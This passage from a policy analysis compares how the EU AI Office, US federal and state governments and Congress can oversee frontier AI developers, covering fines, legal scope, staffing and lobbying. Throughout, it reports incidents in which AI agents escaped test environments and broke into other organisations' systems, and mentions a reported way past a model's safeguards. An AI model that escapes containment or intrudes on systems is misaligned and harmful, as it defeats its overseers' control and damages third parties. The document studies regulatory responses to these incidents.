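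The state laws are much weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that California has no systematic way to check whether a company complies, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far smaller than the EU's turnover-based fines. Illinois will have its audits from 2028, but none of these laws grants anything like the Commission's power to demand a model's weights and have its own experts test it. Congress could also override the state laws, as the White House has asked it to do. EU rules would then be among the few binding ones left for American developers.

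The EU could also still become a model for others in verification. Legislators in California and New York dropped mandatory outside checks when companies objected. If the AI Office manages to examine a frontier model without leaking its weights or delaying its release for months, supporters of a stronger American law will have an answer to those objections. European evaluation methods could also reach California through a standards body, without legislators copying an EU law, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. Someone who hopes to influence American rules from Brussels is therefore more likely to succeed by working on evaluation and inspection than by drafting another disclosure rule.

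## Whether the EU can and will enforce its rules

The AI Office could give other governments methods worth copying by examining a frontier model, but the Commission had not announced any such examination by early December 2026. In its first four months with full powers, the Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions and was reportedly preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

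### The first four months

In the year before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, it helped companies implement the rules and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach at the time as very cooperative.

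According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler is probably closer to the events, since his clients are the kind of company that received the requests. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds optional, but a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined just for refusing one (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Makers of ordinary AI systems can refuse a simple request, and the Commission can punish them only for a misleading reply.

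The Commission did not say who had received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not sent them to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The Commission sent the questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in the informal talks. Companies that talk to the AI Office thus seem to receive fewer formal demands.

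By then the Commission also had to deal with more serious incidents, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these over the summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations. Both developers told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Google announced a similar case in September.

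Reports differ on when the Commission formally asked about these incidents. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described both companies as under investigation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds from the same report that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, also dates the Commission's approach to October. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents "last Friday", 6 November.

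These dates are compatible if the Commission asked in October and sent further questions on 6 November. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, supports this by reporting two requests to each company. But the only earlier request Virkkunen mentioned was the general one about outside testing and monitoring, so the October contact may have been less formal than the reports suggest.

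In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. It received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission had not fined anyone, and a spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

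Developers must report serious incidents. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that both developers had done so, but she also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May. A regulator that relies on developers to report incidents will miss those they overlook or prefer to keep quiet.

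### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The agents escaped during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this exemption to product-oriented testing, so it isn't limited to academics. Recital 97 of the preamble also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

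Four members of the European Parliament therefore argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He said the Act is built around the moment of sale, so it is unclear how it applies to a model that has never been on sale but has interacted with real systems.

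The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until they retire the model. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports his view and the four lawmakers' view.

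The Commission's reading has some support in the text. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that come from developing a model, which would mean little if the duty covered only what happens after release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) separates two questions that people often confuse: whether the Act covers a model that a company only ever uses internally, and what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. On the second question, the Code of Practice tells developers to take measures throughout the model's life, including before it reaches the market.

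One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as becoming enforceable when a model goes on sale but also covering what the developer did before then. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and starts selling it in Europe in June. The Commission has no power over the test until June, when it can ask whether the developer properly assessed and reduced the test's risks, and fine the developer if not. If the developer cancels the model in May, the Commission never gets that power.

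The Commission goes further, saying it can act during the test. Regnier's condition, that the accident must affect the internal market, comes from the definition of a systemic risk. That definition determines which harms are serious enough to count, not when the law starts to apply, so his condition doesn't fully answer the lawmakers.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is operating in such conditions, but the Act defines this kind of testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not fit an accident in a test that the developer meant to keep isolated.

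The exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has a much easier argument if any of the models were already on sale. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, says that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was the company's flagship. If Europeans could already buy that model in July, OpenAI can't rely on the exclusion for it, however a court would treat unreleased models. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another possible argument, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

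Timing could also make fines harder to impose. The best-known incidents took place before 2 August 2026, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. EU courts generally don't allow a heavier penalty than the law provided for at the time of the offence, so a fine would probably have to rest on failures that continued after 2 August, such as leaving safeguards unrepaired. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

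Even a favourable ruling might not give the Commission a useful remedy, because ordering a model's withdrawal from the European market has no effect if the model isn't on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and is now using another. He suggested requiring specific precautions, such as no internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. The Commission could probably get a promise like that from a company that wants to keep selling its other models in Europe, but it would have much less power over a developer that had stopped caring about European sales.

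So the Commission has a fairly good case when a model is on sale or later goes on sale, but a poor one when a company only ever uses it internally. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, argues that the Act could still apply to internal AI systems once a company deploys them, or once its staff in Europe use their output. This would cover many companies, since several American developers have European offices. But the clause about output concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55 imposes safety duties on the providers of models, so the clause might not trigger those duties. The AI Office may therefore be unable to inspect a powerful system that a developer keeps for its own research, which is the case that worries some people most.

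### Staff, access and outside evaluators

About 40 people supervise the safety of all the frontier models sold in the EU, although published figures for the AI Office's staff differ. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan put the unit at 36 people on 28 July. Three days later, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Office was expanding by 38, yet The New Indian Express later gave a total of only about 125. The 38 may have been unfilled posts, or the existing safety unit described as new.

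That is a small team for the work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also notes that the Digital Omnibus expanded the Office's duties, which now include supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model and AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. These duties could easily take staff away from work on catastrophic risks, because millions of people use such products and some of them will complain.

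The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on someone else's model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). One engineer who reports a skipped test could save the safety unit months of work. But most of the relevant engineers work in California, and they would have to know that the channel exists and trust it.

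Access to models is another weakness. In May 2026, before the Commission could compel access, OpenAI offered it access to a new cyber model. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* noted that the British AI Security Institute was the only public authority that had been able to test Mythos directly. Regnier promised that the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

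The access came in September, but it went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, but received Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced it. The Commission did not say whether political pressure had made the difference. ENISA is testing the models to improve Europe's defences, which is useful but does not check whether Anthropic obeys Article 55.

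American export controls contributed to the delay, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The Commission has the legal power to demand a model's weights. But if the US government forbids the developer to hand them over, the developer has to break either EU or US law, and a company based in San Francisco will probably obey the US government. The AI Office could fine the company or restrict the model in Europe, but it still couldn't examine the model.

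The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, which would partly make up for its lack of staff. The obvious candidates are the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, but they serve for two years and mostly have academic jobs, so the AI Office cannot count on them full-time. The panel can also alert the Office to a systemic risk, which is enough to trigger an evaluation. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, including whether people will still be able to monitor what models are doing.

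Christoph thinks that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Using outsiders is also risky. KultureGeek traces the Anthropic incidents to a configuration mistake at an outside testing partner, which gave the models real internet access instead of a simulation. An evaluator working for the AI Office could make the same mistake, and one such accident would probably set back European inspections for years.

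### What a fine would cost

Christoph calculates that the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion. The percentage applies to the whole group's turnover, so revenue from search advertising counts as well as AI revenue. But the Commission seldom imposes fines near the maximum. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. That was less than 0.3 per cent of the turnover implied by Christoph's figure, or about a tenth of the AI Act's maximum.

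The maximum fines for OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller, and press reports of their revenue make the fines look larger than they are. Newspapers usually report run-rate revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but the Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue rises steadily from €1 billion in January to €3 billion in December. Its run rate at the end of the year is €36 billion, but its turnover for the year is €24 billion. The maximum fine would therefore be €720 million, not the €1.08 billion calculated from the run rate. The leading developers raise far more than that in a single funding round.

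A ban from the European market would cost the same developer more than the maximum fine. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, it would be earning €600 million a month there by December, so its losses would exceed the fine in less than six weeks. But a ban would also take the model away from European companies and hospitals, which would complain loudly, so the threat of a ban is less believable than the threat of a fine.

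Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or refusing access at 1 per cent of turnover, but Article 101 sets it at 3 per cent, the same as for other breaches. If the maximum for refusal were lower, a developer with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to fail one.

### How long EU cases take

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, allow higher maximum fines than the AI Act's rules for frontier models: 4 and 6 per cent of turnover. Their record shows how long a case can take:

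| Case | Law | Opened | Decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (France) | GDPR | May 2018 | January 2019 | €50 million |
| Meta (Ireland) | GDPR | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok (Ireland) | GDPR | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million |
| TikTok Lite (Commission) | DSA | April 2024 | August 2024 | Binding promise to withdraw a rewards scheme |
| X (Commission) | DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million |

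The Meta fine, the largest under the GDPR, was about 1 per cent of the company's turnover. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and Christoph blames much of the delay on their uneven resources and inconsistent application of the law. The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the DSA's rules for the largest platforms, so the DSA is a better guide than the GDPR to how the rules for models will be enforced.

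The Commission opened its case against X about four months after the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027 would keep almost the same pace, coming four or five months after the AI Office gained its powers. If that case took as long as the one against X, the Commission would decide it around the end of 2028, and the company could still appeal. The fine itself would matter little to anyone who expects the most dangerous systems before then.

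But the TikTok Lite case took only 105 days, because the company chose to make a binding promise to drop its rewards scheme. The AI Act allows such promises too. Christoph argues that platforms took the DSA more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing its preliminary findings, well before it had fined anyone. A developer whose agents have just hacked strangers has good reason to settle quickly, and a promise about how it isolates its tests would do more for safety than a €120 million fine. However, the Commission would find that promise harder to check than whether an app has dropped a rewards scheme.

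### Political will

The Digital Omnibus is the main reason to doubt that the EU wants to be strict. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

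The EU's choice of which rules to postpone suggests that it was worried about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report made competitiveness a priority in Brussels, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. In the same speech he said that the first rules had taken effect without major complications, and he praised the Code of Practice. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European companies, while the safety duties for frontier models fall on a handful of developers, nearly all of them foreign. Concern for Europe's competitiveness is therefore a weak reason to be lenient with OpenAI, at least until a European developer such as Mistral finds the same duties too expensive.

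American pressure is more likely to hold the Commission back. After the Google fine, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares reported in July. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. A few weeks after the Commission fined X in December 2025, the United States also punished five Europeans by barring them from entering the country. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and several campaigners against online abuse. Officials and activists who work on AI enforcement have reason to worry about similar bans.

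An EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. This dependence is more worrying than the threats, since it will grow as European companies and governments adopt American AI. Benifei doubts that the AI Office has enough political backing, and he wants it to be able to act independently.

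But the threats did not stop the Commission from fining X or Google, and it seems ready to open cases against two American developers that signed the Code of Practice. These cases are easier to defend than most. The companies have admitted what happened, Virkkunen points out that several US states are investigating too, and the heads of both companies have called for slower development. An American president would find it harder to call questions about escaped agents an attack on American innovation than to say that of a fine over how Google ranks search results.

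So far the Commission has been willing to ask American developers hard questions, which is more than some sceptics expected, but it has not ordered any of them to do anything expensive. Over the next two years it will probably get promises of better containment and faster incident reports, and perhaps impose a modest fine. It is unlikely to take a leading American model off the European market in that time unless a serious accident happens in Europe first.

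## What the same effort could achieve in the United States

The European Commission is unlikely to take a leading American model off the market in the next two years, but the US government in effect took two off the market in one evening. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The order did not explain the security concern, but the company understood that officials had heard of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

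Access returned about two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), using the word differently from safety researchers.

### What only Washington can do

The June order was an export control. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that the United States had until then mostly used such controls on chips and other tools for building AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

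The US government also decides how many advanced American chips Chinese developers can buy. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Europe's nearest equivalent is control over exports of ASML's machines, but the Dutch government issues those licences, not the EU.

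Military use is a third area where the US government has no European rival. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the Pentagon use its AI as it wished or risk losing its government contracts. Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic, ABD'nin güvenlik talimatı sonrası yeni yapay zeka modellerine erişimi askıya aldı* (Oran, 2026) reports that Trump then told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk on 6 March, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

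The companies' headquarters and most of their senior staff are in the United States. American courts can order searches there, and Congress can make executives testify. A federal law could also cover models that companies use only internally, where the AI Act is weakest.

None of this makes Washington a good safety regulator. The administration punished Anthropic for limiting what its models could be used for, and later shut down two of them over what the company considered a narrow flaw. Two days before the June order, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, but it complained that this use of power was neither fair nor based on facts. The United States therefore has strong powers and few settled rules for using them on AI models, which is a good reason to want competent people near the decisions, if they can get there. But an official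 told CNBC that Lutnick had sent the order himself, with help from his department's export-control bureau, so an outside researcher would have few people to persuade.

### What the accord binds anyone to

The administration has mostly asked developers for promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. The companies promised four layers of checks:

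- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Meta signed, although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no government auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose who audits it and, for now, what counts as passing.

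The promises got deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. That is fast compared with Brussels, where the Code took about a year to draft, although it is easier to move quickly when companies don't face fines.

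The closest thing to a sanction is consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a developer that announced an audit and then skipped it. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such investigations often end without charges.

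The accord may still offer technical researchers more to do than its legal status suggests. Somebody has to write the minimum standards by the end of January and decide what the auditors will examine. But the companies control that work, so a researcher would have to work for a developer or an auditor to take part. Someone who designs a demanding audit could also lose the contract to a firm with an easier one.

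The federal government's role is still taking shape. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, and to consult public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). A safety organization can reasonably hope to be heard, though it is harder to say whether the force will take its advice seriously.

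The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is easy to confuse with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Its job is not to check whether American developers test their models properly.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026 the administration was reportedly considering requiring some models to get government clearance before release, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the approval of new drugs (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). The order that Trump signed in June set up a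 much weaker, voluntary scheme. Such a large change within weeks suggests that federal policy is less fixed than its opponents often assume.

Vance is another example. Whittlestone recalls that Vance told the Paris summit in early 2025, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." By December 2026 he belonged to a body that was setting dates for safety audits. She advises having regulation drafted in advance because of swings like this.

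### Congress after the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, so this isn't a mandate to regulate catastrophic risks.

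Democrats can now hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help, but they can't legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both houses, and they are 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Three of its six sponsors are Republicans, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws, and addresses transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In a press release from Rep. Trahan's office, Republican sponsor Erin Houchin cited a model that had escaped its developer's testing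 environment that week and said such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

An earlier draft from June suggests how far the two parties were willing to go together. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes licensed auditors who would inspect the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $300 million over three years. The audits would then lapse unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would still have given American auditors better access than any state law does.

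The AI Kill Switch Act is stronger in one respect. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, introduced it with Republican Nathaniel Moran. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident, and a developer that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. This leaves a gap, because the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill nearly reproduces the European problem with Article 2(8), and someone who knows that dispute could help American lawmakers avoid it.

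Researchers can offer such help to more people in Congress than they could a year ago. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its more than two dozen members plan to write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Congressional offices are small and few of their staff know much about machine learning, so a researcher who can explain an incident within a day could quickly become useful. But such help may not be enough to get bills passed, and neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

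### The attempt to override state law

Companies and the White House want one national standard. They have spent well over a year trying to get rid of state rules on AI development, a step that American lawyers call preemption:

- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025.** Trump signed an executive order that set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund.
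- **March 2026.** The White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).
- **June 2026.** The draft by Obernolte and Trahan included a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI.
- **July 2026.** The FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, would bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

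None of this had become a statute by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal pressure can still work without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker version in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled.

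In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill much like California's, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to a leading state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Four months later Fiefia won 69.5 per cent of the vote in a Republican primary against a sitting senator. He plans to bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

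The midterms have probably ended any chance of a sweeping override of state laws for now. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would replace only weaker state laws. She may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The changes would make the bill better for safety, but they would remove what the industry and the White House most wanted from a federal law. Trump may therefore be less likely to sign a version that passes the House easily.

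Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need to be able to follow one set of rules in all 50 states, and that conflicting rules cost small businesses the most. This is a reasonable complaint about AI rules in general, but it is weaker against the frontier laws, which are nearly alike and mainly cover very large companies.

### How three states passed their laws

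California's law, SB 53, has the clearest link to researchers' advice. The state lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and a sister organization of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, co-sponsored Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. After Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, he commissioned an expert report led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The final version, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents and outside assessment. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow the report.

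The first three recommendations became binding duties or protections. The fourth, which would have let outsiders check the rest, was reduced to a duty to disclose whether outsiders had been involved. The researchers' success also depended on a governor who had already decided that he wanted some kind of law. He listened to the heads of major institutions, so a newcomer could more realistically have helped to write the report than have been asked to lead it.

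New York's RAISE Act owed much to its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores, who has a degree in computer science, and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Researchers' advice reached the final text partly through the sponsors, but more through the wording that Governor Hochul later brought in from California.

Illinois went further by requiring yearly audits. Particular researchers are harder to credit for this, but the idea was already in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024. The audit requirement also failed in New York before becoming law in Illinois. Work on a failed bill can therefore still influence law in another state two years later.

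State politics also offers many more chances than Congress does. CCIA counted 1,134 state bills on all kinds of AI issues in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The November elections gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more states. More states seem likely to copy the California or Illinois law in 2027. But each copy adds less than the first, because a developer that already publishes a safety plan for California can send the same one elsewhere. A researcher would do more good by getting a second large state to require real audits.

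### What the money buys

Technology companies can outspend safety groups many times over. Meta alone reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on all subjects including AI. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC puts the companies' total for 2025 at "hundreds of millions of dollars", but he opposes the companies and gives no breakdown.

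This money has had mixed results. The industry got changes to bills in California and New York, but lost the Senate vote 99 to 1. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Lobbyists seem to do best at removing a costly clause late in the process, when few people are watching, and worst in open votes on whether states may regulate at all. One more person who reads the amendments and can explain what the audits in a deleted clause would have caught may help more than another campaigner.

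### Is a small chance in Washington worth more than a better one in Brussels?

Those who favour working on US policy argue that a federal law would have such wide reach that even a tiny chance of securing one is worth more than a good chance of improving a European guideline. Opponents reply that the current president has resisted binding rules, that rich companies lobby against every strong clause, and that so many people already try to influence each federal bill that one more would hardly be noticed.

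Suppose a year of work in Brussels has a one-in-500 chance of adding a valuable test to what the AI Office requires, while a year in Washington has a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding whether Congress passes a frontier AI law. Washington is then the better choice only if the law would do more than 20 times as much good as the test. That is believable for a law that creates a power to inspect models and stop them before release. It is much less believable for the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its main duties resemble those in laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

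Nobody can measure these chances, and anyone can justify any long shot by assuming large enough stakes. A federal law looks more likely if Obernolte stays with Trahan's bill, or if Clayton's February report recommends legislation. It looks less likely if the White House insists on a full override and Democrats refuse, since both sides could accept that stalemate until Trump leaves office in January 2029.

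The sceptics' case is weaker than it was before the summer of 2026. Developers have admitted that their agents broke into other organizations, the House has changed hands, and an administration that had mocked AI safety has asked companies to hire auditors. But a federal statute still needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, so the odds of one passing in the next two years are well below even. Over that period, the better options in the United States are probably the state legislatures, congressional oversight and the technical work behind the accord. Like work in Brussels, these offer a good chance of a modest result. The argument that work in Washington is far more valuable than work in Brussels depends on passing a federal law, or on having researchers in place when a crisis makes one possible.

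### Which routes are open to non-citizens

Citizenship and clearance rules keep most Europeans out of the federal jobs closest to the powers that make Washington attractive. However, congressional offices can pay some green-card holders who are seeking citizenship.

State governments are somewhat more open to non-citizens. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that a state can't exclude them from its whole civil service, but it let states reserve policymaking posts for citizens, and those are the posts a safety researcher would want.

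Most of the realistic openings are outside government. Think tanks, universities, auditors and AI companies can employ foreigners who get a visa. Universities and some non-profit research organizations can apply for H-1B work visas at any time of year, without entering the annual lottery. In September 2025 Trump added a $100,000 charge to many new H-1B applications for people abroad. It was initially set to last twelve months, so anyone considering this route would need to check whether it still applies. Foreigners who work for an AI developer also risk losing access to its best models, as Anthropic's foreign staff did under the June order.

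People can also contribute from Europe. Anyone may answer a federal agency's request for comments, and a state legislator can use a good analysis of audit methods wherever it was written. But federal law bars foreigners without a green card from donating to American election campaigns at any level, so a European philanthropist can pay for research but can't donate to a candidate whom Leading the Future is trying to defeat.

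## What the same effort could achieve in the United Kingdom and China

Foreigners who can't get a federal job in Washington may be able to test American models for the British government at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has said in job adverts that it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but some posts require a security clearance, which usually depends on how long the applicant has lived in the UK.

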